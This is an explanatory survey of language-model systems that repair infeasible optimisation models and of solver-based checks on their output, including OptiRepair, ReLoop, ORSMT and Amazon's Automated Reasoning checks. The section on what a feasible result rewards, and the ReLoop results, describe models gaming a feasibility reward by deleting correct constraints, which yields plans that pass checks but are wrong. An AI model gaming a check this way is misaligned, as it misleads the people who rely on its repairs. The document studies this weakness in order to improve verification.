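| Wrong storage costs | Costs | 100% | 100% |
| Most of each delivery missing | Costs | 50% | 92% |
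| Demand with the wrong sign | Costs | 36% | 88% |
| Orders forced to grow upstream | Order swings | 7% | 89% |

The general models did best when the IIS pointed directly to the error, as it does for an impossible stock level, and worst when an error at one stage caused conflicts at others.

The small models had trained on 692 problems from the same generator, with the same ten kinds of error, so the comparison is between specialized and general models and does not show how the small models would handle other kinds of error. The general models' 27.6% average also overstates their ability to repair problems, because the 30 problems with wrong storage costs were feasible from the start. If no model made those infeasible, the average on the other 254 was about 19%.

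Ao and colleagues report that roughly one in four feasible repairs by the general models failed the operational checks. That average includes three models that failed mostly because they did not follow the required answer format. For the other 19 models, about one in eight feasible repairs failed. For the better trained pipeline, about one in six failed, so training mainly taught the models to produce feasible repairs.

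The newest of the 22 models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and current models would probably do better, but the checks have the same weaknesses whichever model makes the repair.

### What a feasible result rewards

In these test problems, every IIS includes at least one constraint that the planted error affected, because the original constraints were feasible together. But an IIS contains 12.3 constraints on average, and dropping any one of them removes that conflict. If no other conflict remains, the solver reports success whether the agent corrected the faulty constraint or deleted a correct one. In the earlier order problem, deleting the demand constraint would count as a successful repair, even though the resulting order would be empty.

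A model trained on this signal can learn to delete whichever requirements make the problem infeasible. OptiRepair scores a complete attempt +150 if the plan is feasible and passes the checks, +75 if it is feasible but fails them, and −50 if it is still infeasible. An agent that cannot find the right repair therefore scores 125 points more by making the problem feasible in any way it can than by leaving it infeasible.

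In training the first phase, Ao and colleagues rewarded the model for changing constraints in the IIS and penalized it for changing others. This discourages random deletions, but the model can also earn the reward by changing a correct constraint in the IIS instead of the faulty one. For wrong lead times and low capacities, they also replaced training examples whose repairs failed the operational checks.

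The second phase can catch a bad repair only if it visibly affects the plan, for example by making stock vary wildly or altering costs, so it cannot catch one that produces a sensible-looking plan for the wrong supply chain. For example, if the planted error gives the warehouse's demand the wrong sign and the agent deletes the constraints that link this demand to the retailer's orders, the warehouse no longer has to supply the retailer. The repair would still pass, because only the cost check runs for this kind of error and the deletion changes no costs.

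The choice of checks also depends on knowing which error the program planted. Ao and colleagues leave out checks that even a correct repair could fail, so they don't use the order amplification check for any of the ten errors. A company with an infeasible model does not know what kind of error it has, so it would have to run all five checks and reject some good repairs, or guess which checks apply.

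Ao and colleagues conclude that companies will gain more from writing down what makes a plan sensible than from using a larger model. Such rules test only whether a plan is plausible. Someone still has to check a capacity of 70 against the equipment records or the contract to find out whether it is correct.

### Asking the user

*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) introduced OptiChat, an early system for discussing an infeasible problem with its user. OptiChat uses GPT-4 to explain an IIS in ordinary language and suggest which figures to change. Its instructions include examples of what a company can adjust in practice, such as the size of a storage tank, and what it cannot, such as the number of hours in a day. Once the user agrees which figures may change, the solver minimises the total slack on those figures alone.

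If a user wants to make a change that OptiChat advises against, OptiChat warns about the consequences and asks for confirmation. In a study with 15 people, inexperienced users reported repairing 88% of their problems and experienced users 97%. As in OptiRepair, the researchers had made feasible problems infeasible, and a repair could count as a success without restoring the original figures.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, applied the same idea to travel. GPT-4 translates a request into code for the SMT solver Z3. If no trip satisfies the request, the model receives an unsatisfiable core, looks up flights and other information, and suggests a change. In one example, there is no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the model looks for cities that do have a flight and suggests one. The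 user can accept or refuse the suggestion, or state a preference. Once they agree on a change, the model edits the code and runs the solver again.

The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for international Christmas trips and 12 for trips within the United States. They simulated users who accepted every suggestion and users who refused to give up one particular requirement. With up to 20 rounds of suggestions, the system found a plan in the following percentages of cases:

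| Simulated user | 39 requests | 12 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92.3 | 100 |
| Will not change the destinations | 92.3 | 100 |
| Will not change the budget | 61.5 | 83.3 |
| Average over all simulated users | 81.6 | 91.7 |

With a limit of 10 rounds, the averages were 78.6% and 85.0%. When the model had no solver and had to list its changes in one go, the averages were about 25% on both sets. The second set is so small that each request accounts for more than eight percentage points.

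Some of the failures may have been correct answers. If no trip fits a traveller's budget and the traveller will not raise it, the system should report that and stop, but this counts as a failure when the success rate includes only finished plans.

In this design, the model may also change more than the user agreed to, because the user approves a suggestion in words and the model then rewrites the code. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) adapts the method to avoid generated code. A language model extracts the requirements once, and a fixed program turns them into constraints. The model can still misread a requirement, but it cannot delete a rule from the program.

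### Travel planning in 2026

Current models are much better at recognising an impossible trip than at planning a possible one. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 travel requests that had a solution and 267 that did not. The models had search tools but no solver. The best model, GPT-5.6, named the correct reason for 97.0% of the impossible requests. These reasons included a hotel that does not exist, a missing flight and a budget below the cheapest trip. GPT-5.6 produced a plan that met every requirement for only 46.2% of the possible requests, and the median model did so for 6.6%.

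Most of GPT-5.6's failures came from needs the traveller had not stated, such as the facilities a disabled traveller requires. It met these needs in 46.3% of the relevant tasks, but it succeeded at least 86.7% of the time on every other measure. A solver would not help with these needs unless somebody first turned them into constraints.

Solvers do help with limits that the request states. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that combines separate programs for the itinerary, budget and packing. The planner accepts a trip only if simulated prices have at least a 90% probability of staying within the budget. It found a plan whenever an exhaustive search of the same options found one. Leading language models with the same tools produced valid plans for 61% to 69% of the requests that could be met, and overspent in 15% to 30% of cases.

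When no plan exists, the planner considers the budget, the trip length and the month separately, looking for the smallest change to each that would make a plan possible. For four days in Lisbon, it might offer a choice between spending $200 more, staying three days or travelling in another month. It verifies each option with a full planning run before offering it, so the user does not agree to a change that still leaves no plan.

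The options are only as reliable as the price data. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more than the planner assumed, only 0.7% of its accepted plans still met the budget rule.

### Offering several compromises

Dev and colleagues' planner changes one thing at a time. Li and colleagues, whose delivery-route system came up earlier, instead offer a range of compromises. Their system discards a set of routes if another is at least as good on both distance and total constraint violation, and better on one. Suppose three plans have these results:

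| Plan | Distance | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | 2 hours |
| B | 120 km | 1 hour |
| C | 130 km | 1.5 hours |

Plan B is shorter and less late than plan C, so the system drops C. It keeps both A and B because choosing between them depends on whether an hour's delay matters more than 20 km of driving. Minimising lateness alone would return only B.

To find these plans, the system repeatedly removes some customers from the routes, reinserts them and keeps the best results. A language model then writes a program that turns each plan into a suggested change to the constraints. The simpler of two methods sets each broken limit to the value the plan needs, so plan B might lead to the suggestion "allow this delivery to be one hour late". The second method looks for changed constraints under which the plan would be optimal as well as feasible, but the models wrote correct programs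 for it less often.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 50 types of infeasible routing problem, each with 25 locations. It scored far better than OptiChat on measures of how well a set of plans covers the possible compromises. Returning many plans gives a system an advantage on these measures over one that returns a single repair, so the scores are not evidence that users made better decisions.

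Adding all violations into one score can also hide which ones can be waived. A plan that overloads a lorry may score better than one that delivers a parcel late. The customer may agree to the late delivery, but neither the customer nor the planner can waive a legal weight limit.

### Who may waive a constraint

*ATLAS* (2025), another travel planner, separates the constraints that a user states from those that follow from common sense and physical reality. For repairs, it is also necessary to know who has the authority to change each one:

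| Constraint | Who can change it | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own budget or dates | The user | Suggest a change |
| A supplier's minimum order | The supplier | Draft a request |
| A legal or safety limit | The responsible authority, if anyone | Report the conflict |
| The hours in a day | Nobody | Look for a change elsewhere |

A traveller who raises the budget enlarges both the extracted feasible set E and the true feasible set T, because the traveller decides the budget. A traveller who agrees to ignore an airline's safety rule enlarges only E, so the check can accept a trip outside T that remains unsafe despite the traveller's approval.

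Correcting a constraint is different from waiving it. If a contract says 500 and the model read 50, the system should restore 500 because the contract says so, no matter who owns the constraint. A user's approval is not evidence of what the contract says. Constraints that the user may not waive should therefore stay in the diagnosis so that somebody can reread them, even though the repair step must not relax them.

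A program can enforce this by storing an owner with each constraint and giving slack only to those the current user owns. If a language model assigns the owners, it can make mistakes too, so a constraint with no confirmed owner should stay fixed. OptiChat's warning and confirmation suit an unusual change to the user's own budget, but not a change to a safety limit, because the user could remove the limit with one more click.

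### When a repair loop should stop

Most of these systems stop after a fixed number of attempts. This prevents an endless loop, but reaching the limit does not show whether an acceptable repair exists.

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) translates business problems into solver code. When the solver reports infeasibility, ORPilot has a language model rewrite the code and tries again. Xie notes that this helps if the first translation was wrong. If the translation was right and the requirements contradict each other, retrying is harmful, because any version that the solver can satisfy must have changed the requirements. In that case, Xie recommends telling the user about the conflict and stopping.

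Xie suggests training a classifier to distinguish the two cases. But the classifier could also be wrong, and the order problem showed that the extracted constraints alone are not enough to distinguish them. Comparing each constraint in the IIS with its source is more reliable. The model may change a constraint only if it can point to the words it misread. If every constraint in the IIS matches its source, the model has nothing to retranslate.

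To test whether the user can resolve the conflict, the system can then remove every constraint the user may waive and run the solver once. If the problem is still infeasible, no concession from this user can help, and the system should stop asking for one. In the order problem, a buyer who controls only the budget cannot fix the plan, because the supplier caps conflict with demand whatever the budget is. The system should instead ask the suppliers or whoever set the demand figure.

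If the user can resolve the conflict, the system should offer the possible changes and accept a refusal as final. A loop that keeps making suggestions until the user agrees has the same bias as one that keeps rewriting code until the solver finds a solution. A time-out should also end the loop without approval.

The last check has to cover the whole plan, because separate repair loops can each produce a feasible result that becomes infeasible when the results are combined. When Dev and colleagues ran their three travel programs one after another, the combined plan broke a shared limit for 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a feasible plan. *OptiLoop* (2026) similarly found that some errors in optimisation programs written by language models appeared only when the programs had to work together.

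Before anyone acts on a repaired plan, a program should also list every difference between the original constraints and costs and the final ones, which needs no language model. In the OptiRepair example, the list would show the retailer's capacity rising from 20 to 70 and its storage cost falling from $8 to $3. A planner who knows the warehouse could check the new capacity and reject the new storage cost.

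## Models that solve but describe the wrong problem: ReLoop, falsification tests and ORSMT

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models write optimisation programs for 190 retail planning problems. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the solver found a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems, but only one of the 190 programs (0.5%) gave the right answer. With Claude Opus 4.6, the solver found a feasible plan for 72.1% of the problems, but 22.6% of the programs gave the right answer.

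In each problem, a retailer must decide how much of each product to order and when, given shelf lives, storage limits and other conditions that affect one another. The researchers wrote a reference model for each type of problem and counted a program as correct if its lowest cost was within 0.01% of the reference cost. Allowing an error of 1% raises DeepSeek's score only to 3.7%.

In these problems, feasibility is weak evidence that a model is correct, because the retailer can leave demand unmet and pay a penalty. Like the emergency purchases in Contract2Plan, this option gives almost every version of the problem a solution, including wrong ones. For example, a program must include a constraint that the retailer starts with no older stock. Without this constraint, the solver can meet demand with free stock that doesn't exist, and the total cost falls to almost zero.

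### What a missing constraint does

Suppose a company earns $30 on each chair it makes. A chair takes 2 hours of work, and the company has 200 hours. It has enough wood for 120 chairs and owes a customer at least 20. If x is the number of chairs, the model is:

- maximise 30x
- hours: 2x ≤ 200
- wood: x ≤ 120
- order: x ≥ 20

The best plan is to make 100 chairs, for a profit of $3,000. If a language model leaves out the hours constraint, the solver returns 120 chairs and a profit of $3,600. It reports this plan as optimal and gives no warning, although the plan needs 240 hours.

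A missing constraint does more damage when the solver chooses the plan than when it checks a plan proposed by someone else. If a network proposes 80 chairs, the check gives the right answer even without the hours constraint. But a solver maximizing profit will go past 100 chairs if no constraint prevents it.

The error can also stay hidden. If the company had wood for only 90 chairs, the correct and faulty programs would both return 90. The difference would appear only when the company bought more wood.

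*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how errors in E affect the result when the solver chooses the plan itself. If too many constraints make E too small, the solver may find no plan or miss the best one, but any plan it returns is valid. For instance, misreading 200 hours as 100 gives 50 chairs, which the company can make. If too few constraints make E too large, the solver can return an impossible plan, like the 120 chairs.

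Wang and colleagues tested three language models on 2,565 instances of 100 puzzles and planning problems. When the models wrote constraints for the solver OR-Tools, between 8.3% and 18.3% of the instances ended in a wrong answer. Checked against a reference model, 84% to 100% of these wrong answers were infeasible, and most of the others were valid but not optimal.

The researchers then audited 750 of the rejected answers. In 38%, the language model had dropped constraints from a long description. Another 36% were rejected because the output format was unclear, for example about how to record a patient who receives no kidney in an exchange, so not every rejected answer was a bad plan. In the rest, the model had applied the template of a more familiar problem or misread a special value. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex treated a fuel cost of 0 as "no road" when it meant a move that used no fuel.

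Sending the program back to the language model for another attempt does not help with a dropped constraint, because the solver reports an optimal plan and the model has no error message to work from.

Asking for faster programs can introduce further errors. When the prompt also asked for efficiency, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, while the other two models' shares rose by less than one percentage point. In one problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added a limit intended to exclude only inferior plans, but it sometimes excluded the best plan, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%.

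### ReLoop's threshold test

ReLoop looks for missing constraints by making a large change to one number and solving again. A language model first lists up to ten constraints that the description requires, with the numbers that control them. A program then multiplies a capacity by 0.001, a requirement by 100 or another kind of number by 0.01, and measures how much the best value changes:

- less than 5%: the constraint is probably missing, so ReLoop asks for a repair
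- 5% to 30%: ReLoop records the result but takes no action
- more than 30%, or no feasible plan: the constraint is present

It tests the costs and revenues in the objective in a similar way.

In the chair example, ReLoop reduces the 200 hours to 0.2. The correct program becomes infeasible because the company can no longer make the 20 chairs it owes. The program without the hours constraint still returns 120 chairs, so ReLoop reports a probable omission.

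This test needs no reference answer, but the language model must list the hours constraint. ReLoop uses the same model to write the program and list the constraints, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the model can fail at both tasks for the same reason. If it misses the sentence about hours both times, ReLoop never runs the test.

The test can also wrongly flag a constraint as missing. Suppose the company's warehouse holds 200,000 chairs and the program includes this limit. Multiplying the limit by 0.001 lowers it to 200 chairs, but the best plan is still 100 chairs, so ReLoop reports the limit as missing.

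False alarms can trigger repairs that damage a correct program, so ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the best value by more than 4%. But adding the missing hours constraint lowers the profit from $3,600 to $3,000, a change of 17%. As Lian and colleagues describe it, the rule would undo this repair too, and keep only corrections that barely change the result.

ReLoop has two other parts. Before writing code, the language model works through the problem in steps, including a full mathematical model. If the program then fails to run or the solver finds no plan, ReLoop returns the error to the language model, with an IIS if the problem is infeasible. Adding the parts one at a time gave these percentages on the retail problems:

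| Set-up | Claude: feasible | Claude: correct | DeepSeek: feasible | DeepSeek: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written directly | 72.1 | 22.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 |
| Work in steps | 93.7 | 31.1 | 53.2 | 3.7 |
| Also repair failed programs | 99.5 | 31.1 | 97.4 | 5.8 |
| Also run the threshold tests | 100.0 | 31.1 | 97.4 | 5.8 |

Repairing DeepSeek's failed programs produced about 84 more feasible programs but only 4 more correct ones. For Claude, it produced 11 more feasible programs but no additional correct ones. As in OptiRepair, a repair that aims only for feasibility can turn a program that visibly fails into a feasible one with an error that is harder to notice.

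The threshold tests did not raise the share of correct programs on the retail problems. Lian and colleagues attribute this to errors in the programs' overall structure, since programs with such errors still respond plausibly when one number changes. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 problems with simpler structures, the tests corrected 11 of Claude's programs and broke 2, raising its score from 75.4% to 79.8%.

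### Tests that never flag a faithful model

In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) replace the thresholds with tests based on proofs. They give each number in the description a role, such as capacity, requirement, cost, reward or amount used per unit. A model is faithful if each number appears where its role implies and nowhere else. Each test checks a property that every faithful model must have, so a model that fails a test cannot be faithful.

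A directional test raises a capacity and checks that the best value gets no worse. Every plan that fitted the old capacity also fits the new one, so the solver can still choose the old best plan. Raising a requirement can only remove plans, so the best value must not improve.

A crush test sets a capacity to zero or a requirement to a very large number. The test applies only if a trusted reference formulation becomes infeasible at that setting. A faithful model has the same feasible set as the reference, so it must become infeasible too. In the chair example, the test applies because the company owes 20 chairs. Without that order, making no chairs would be a valid plan even with zero hours available, and the test would not apply.

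These two tests give the following results for four versions of the hours constraint:

| Version | Best plan | With 400 hours | With 0 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 2x ≤ 200 | 100 | 120 | Infeasible |
| Missing | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Reversed: 2x ≥ 200 | 120 | Infeasible | 120 |
| Wrong figure: 0.2x ≤ 200 | 120 | 120 | Infeasible |

The directional test flags the reversed constraint, because more hours should never make the problem infeasible. It cannot flag the missing constraint, because the result stays the same and the test flags only results that get worse. The crush test flags both. Neither test flags the version with 0.2 hours in place of 2, although its plan is just as impossible.

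The crush test also handles the large warehouse correctly, because the correct program becomes infeasible when the warehouse has room for zero chairs instead of 200.

A limit test makes an activity extremely expensive and checks that the result is the same as banning it. Suppose the company must supply 20 chairs and can make them for $40 each or buy them for $50. If making a chair cost a million dollars, the company would buy all 20 for $1,000, as if it had no workshop. But if the program left the cost of making chairs out of its objective, raising that cost would have no effect. The program would still plan to make all 20 and would report a total cost of zero instead of $1,000.

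Li and Hai prove that no useful test of this kind exists for rewards. For example, setting a chair's profit to zero is not the same as banning chairs, because the company might still make them to sell profitable tables with them.

An exchange test swaps all the figures for two interchangeable products. Suppose an oak chair earns $30 and takes 2 hours, a pine chair earns $20 and takes 1 hour, and the only limit is 200 hours. The best plan is 200 pine chairs, for $4,000. After the swap, the best plan is 200 oak chairs, again for $4,000. In a faithful model, the swap changes only the names, so the best value must stay the same.

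In practice, the limit test must use large finite prices, so its guarantee depends on the size of the model's other figures. With test prices of a million and a billion, it wrongly flagged some specially built models in which an activity stayed worthwhile until its price passed 5 billion. Larger test prices removed these false alarms.

Li and Hai also prove that no useful threshold can avoid false alarms. A threshold of zero never flags anything, and for any threshold above zero, they construct correct models with so much spare capacity that the large change has no effect, as in the warehouse example.

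### Errors that the tests must miss

Suppose a program multiplies the hours per chair by 0.1 wherever it uses them, perhaps because of a faulty unit conversion. If v(t) is the correct best value when a chair takes t hours, the faulty program returns v(0.1t). When t rises, 0.1t rises too, so the best value moves in the right direction. When t becomes extremely large, so does 0.1t, and chairs still drop out of the plan. Every test that changes only this number therefore gives a result that a correct model could also give. The crush test also misses the error, because with zero hours available the plan can't include chairs, whether each takes 2 hours or 0.2.

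An exchange test can expose this error by swapping two products and comparing the results. If the program multiplies only the oak chair's hours by 0.1, it recommends 1,000 oak chairs for $30,000 before the swap and 2,000 oak chairs for $40,000 after it. The two dollar values should be equal, so the test flags the program. The test can't detect the error for a company that makes only one kind of chair, because there is no second product to swap.

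Whether the exchange test catches an error also depends on where the error occurs. Suppose the language model misreads the oak chair's time as 0.2 hours and the program uses that figure correctly. The swap moves the 0.2 to the pine chair, the best value stays at $30,000, and the program passes. Li and Hai's system requires every extracted figure to appear in the text, which would catch the 0.2 but not a mistake in which the model gives the oak chair the pine chair's 1 hour.

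The tests can also miss an invented constraint if it never affects a plan while they run. A false limit of 500 chairs makes no difference while the company has wood for only 120, but it would matter if the company grew. The tests also cannot detect that a program has doubled every profit figure, but that error is harmless because the best plan stays the same.

### How many errors the tests catch

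Li and Hai started with 326 correct models of short word problems from a collection called NL4OPT. They created 6,947 faulty versions, each with one error, and ran their own tests and a copy of ReLoop's threshold test. The percentages of models that each method flagged were:

| Change to the model | Li and Hai, with reference | Li and Hai, without reference | ReLoop's threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
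| None (correct model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Constraint missing | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Cost or reward missing | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| Maximises instead of minimises, or the reverse | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| One figure multiplied by 10 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The threshold test catches more errors of most kinds, but it also flags more than half of the correct models. It catches 63.6% of reversed constraints, which is only slightly above its false-alarm rate. The difference is much larger for missing constraints, so a warning from ReLoop is some evidence that a constraint is missing.

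With a reference formulation, Li and Hai's tests detected 56.1% of errors of the five core kinds ("constraint reversed" to "maximises instead of minimises" in the table). A crush test applied to only 270 of the 846 missing constraints, but the tests caught all 270. Without a reference, they detected about 29% of errors of the five kinds and no missing constraints, because nothing left in the program shows that a missing constraint should be there.

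The results without a reference matter more in practice, because a company with a complete trusted formulation would not need a language model to write another. But a crush test needs much less than a complete formulation. A planner can state the single fact that nobody can make chairs in zero hours, and the solver can check whether the program is consistent with it.

Li and Hai's experiment also shows that scoring programs by their answers can miss errors. Of the faulty models with the eight kinds of error that their tests can detect in principle, 23.8% still gave the right best value, as the chair program does when wood is scarce. The tests flagged 40.4% of the models that gave the right value. Lian and colleagues score programs by their best value, so their shares of correct programs could be too high. Wrong reference answers can make such shares too low. In NL4OPT, 18 of 207 published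 answers disagreed with the collection's own formulations.

### When a language model also assigns the roles

In these experiments, the roles came from human annotations. Li and Hai then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, extract the figures and roles from the text and write the optimisation models. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 NL4OPT models that gave the correct optimal value.

A language model reviewed all 155 flagged models against the original text, and people checked part of its work. They found that 119 were correct and the extracted roles were wrong. Another 31 had a different defect from the one reported, and only 5 had the reported defect. For example, if the extraction labels "2 hours per chair" as a capacity, then under the directional test a higher figure should help. A higher figure reduces output, so the test flags a correct program.

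The guarantee of no false alarms therefore holds only if the extracted roles are correct. A failed test proves that the program and the roles are inconsistent, but doesn't show which is wrong.

Li and Hai reduced the problem by skipping some tests when a number's role does not match its place in the program. This cut the flags on models with the correct optimal value from 155 to 13. But the tests also caught a smaller share of the wrong models, down from 27.6% to 15.9%, because a program that puts a number in the wrong place produces the same mismatch as an extraction that gives the number the wrong role.

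A language model that judged each program caught more errors than Li and Hai's tests. On 132 faulty and 60 correct programs, DeepSeek-V4-flash, voting over five answers, caught 93.2% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. The tests caught 47.7% and wrongly flagged none. Excluding harmless and undetectable changes, the two methods together caught 106 of 108 faulty programs, only one more than the judge alone.

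The tests still help a company decide what to do with a warning. If the roles are reliable, the company can reject a program that fails a test without asking anyone, but a person needs to review a warning from the judge. In either case, the company should not assume a program is correct just because it passed.

### Comparing the written model with the code

Language models often write out a mathematical model before they write the code. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use an SMT solver to check whether the two describe the same problem. Their system converts both into exact formulas and searches for:

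- a decision that the written model allows and the code forbids
- a decision that the code allows and the written model forbids

If the solver proves that no solution is allowed by the code but forbidden by the written model, or the reverse, the two feasible sets are equal. If the written model includes the hours constraint and the code omits it, the solver might return 110 chairs, which the code allows and the written model forbids. This result also points to the missing constraint.

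The queries cover every possible decision, so they also catch an error that the earlier tests missed. If the written model has 2 hours per chair and the code has 0.2, the code again allows 110 chairs and the written model doesn't. The comparison doesn't need roles or a second product.

Two models with the same feasible set can still have different objectives, so ORSMT also searches for two decisions that the models rank differently. A model that doubles every profit passes this test because the ranking stays the same. The code may also contain helper variables that the written model lacks, such as the on-off variables in Contract2Plan. ORSMT only requires that suitable values for these variables exist.

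The method works on linear models with specific numerical values, including those with integer variables. It stores decimals as exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problems described earlier. If it cannot match the main variables in the two versions, it returns "undecided" instead of treating the versions as equal.

When the versions differ, ORSMT can rebuild the code from the written model, or the written model from the code if the written model is missing. It can also show a language model the decision on which the versions disagree and ask for a revision. It then extracts the model from the new code, repeats the required checks, and adopts the repair only if every check passes. Unlike OptiRepair's feasibility test, these checks would reject a repair that deleted the hours constraint from the code but left it in the written model.

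### Why agreement rose more than correctness

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems with language models of six sizes. The results before and after repair were:

| Share of outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written model and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| They match and the answer is correct | 25.2% | 40.2% |
| They match but the answer is not correct | 18.0% | 48.0% |

The last row is the difference between the other two. After repair, the written model and the code led to the same wrong answer in nearly half of all outputs.

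Agreement also became weaker evidence of correctness after repair. The share of matching outputs with a correct answer fell from 58% to 46%. If a language model writes the same constraints once in mathematics and once in code, it has not made a mistake in only one of them. When ORSMT generates the code from the written model, the two match automatically, and any mistake in the written model is copied into the code.

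The rule for choosing repairs also limits the gain. In the version behind these figures, ORSMT keeps the program's original result if it is a finite number. This prevents a repair from replacing a correct answer, but it also keeps wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tried a different rule, in which several repaired candidates vote on the answer, on the 1,905 outputs where the checks had found a mismatch. Of these outputs, 50.9% ended up with matching versions and a correct answer, compared with 44.8% for ReLoop and 49.4% for Opt-Verifier, which relies on judgments by language models.

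As in MANTRA's comparisons, both versions can contain the same error. If the language model overlooks the sentence about hours, the mathematics and the code may both allow 120 chairs, and the solver correctly proves them equal. The same happens if the model reads 2 hours as 0.2 before writing either version.

Two versions can also match because both feasible sets are empty. If both set the number of chairs owed to 200, neither has a solution, so the solver cannot find a decision that one allows and the other forbids. ORSMT therefore has to check separately that a solution exists before it can certify that the models match.

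To find shared omissions, ORSMT can translate sentences from the problem description into separate requirements, then search for a decision that a model allows but a requirement forbids. If the sentence about hours becomes 2x ≤ 200, the solver finds that both versions wrongly allow 110 chairs, and ORSMT can show the sentence they violate. ORSMT leaves sentences it cannot translate "undecided" and does not count them as satisfied. But if it mistranslates a sentence, the requirement will be wrong, and a program based on the same misreading will pass.

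Records from outside the text can expose a shared misreading. Li and Hai mention VRPCoder, a system that tests delivery-route programs with plans that meet all the rules and plans that break exactly one. For the chair company, a plan to make 110 chairs breaks only the hours limit, because there is enough wood and the customer's order is covered. A correct program must reject this plan, but a program that lacks the hours constraint or uses 0.2 hours per chair accepts it. The company can create this test without a formal model if its production records show that 200 hours are not enough for 110 chairs.

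## Chatbot answers checked against a written policy: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The systems described so far check numbers or programs. A chatbot's answer is in ordinary language, so checking it against a written policy means translating both into logic, and either translation can be wrong. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a public service that makes such checks, which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells as Automated Reasoning checks (ARc).

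### Two stages

In the first stage, ARc translates the policy once, before any customer asks a question. It splits the document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each passage in SMT-LIB. ARc then merges variables with similar descriptions and collects the rules into one policy model. For example, one rule for a park's admission fees sets the low-season fee at 0.75 times the basic fee.

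People can then review the policy model, but the service does not require it. ARc displays the rules in English sentences built from fixed templates, because a language model might describe a faulty rule as if it were correct. It also lists unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or look through scenarios the solver generates from the rules. Reading every rule is realistic for a short refund policy, but much harder for a 274-page document that An and colleagues tried, which produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

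In the second stage, language models translate each question and answer into premises, such as "the visitor is a senior", and a conclusion, such as "the visitor can enter". They use only the variables in the policy model. An SMT solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.

### The park example

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy:

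- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and the park sells credits in fives.
- Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it is not. If the visitor buys no credits, the chatbot is right by 35 cents. With 15 credits, the visitor can get in:

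| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Fifteen is the only number that works. Ten credits would bring the total to $37.54, and 20 would cover more than half the fee.

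ARc's verdict is "satisfiable", which means the answer is consistent with the policy but does not follow from it. The solver returns one scenario in which the visitor buys no credits and cannot enter, and another in which the visitor buys 15 and can enter. When An and colleagues gave the same question to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both approved the chatbot's answer. Both considered credits but dismissed them without calculating the total.

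ARc treats the number of credits as a fact missing from the question. Its logic has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "however many credits the visitor buys". One could also argue that the chatbot's answer is false, since a visitor can get in for $35.40. The answer fails the check under either interpretation.

### The seven verdicts

Let M be the policy model, P the premises and C the conclusion. A ⊨ B means that B is true in every case where A is true. ARc goes through these verdicts in order and returns the first that applies. The examples are answers to the same senior:

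| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer of many pages |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "They can enter", if "they" is unclear |
| No translations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The park has lovely views" |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You paid with 30 credits, so you can enter" |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "Without credits, $35.40 is enough" |
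| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "Without credits, $35.40 is not enough" |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | "$35.40 is not enough" |

As with branching plans, the solver tests for "valid" by searching for a counterexample, which here is a case where the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false. ARc has to test for "impossible" first, because anything follows from contradictory premises. In the table's example, no visitor can pay with 30 credits, so the solver would find no counterexample in which a visitor does so and is turned away. Without the earlier test, it would report the answer as "valid".

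The rules may multiply variables together, so the solver cannot settle every case. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service may then time out or return "too complex".

### How the translations are compared

By default, ARc has three language models translate the same question and answer. Two translations can look different but have the same meaning, such as "funds ≥ 50" and "not (funds < 50)", so the solver compares what they imply. For each claim "if P, then C" in any of the translations, the confidence score is the share of translations T that meet two conditions:

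- T ⊨ (P ⇒ C), so the translation supports the claim
- T ⊭ ¬P, so the translation does not rule out the premises

The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P would support any conclusion drawn from it.

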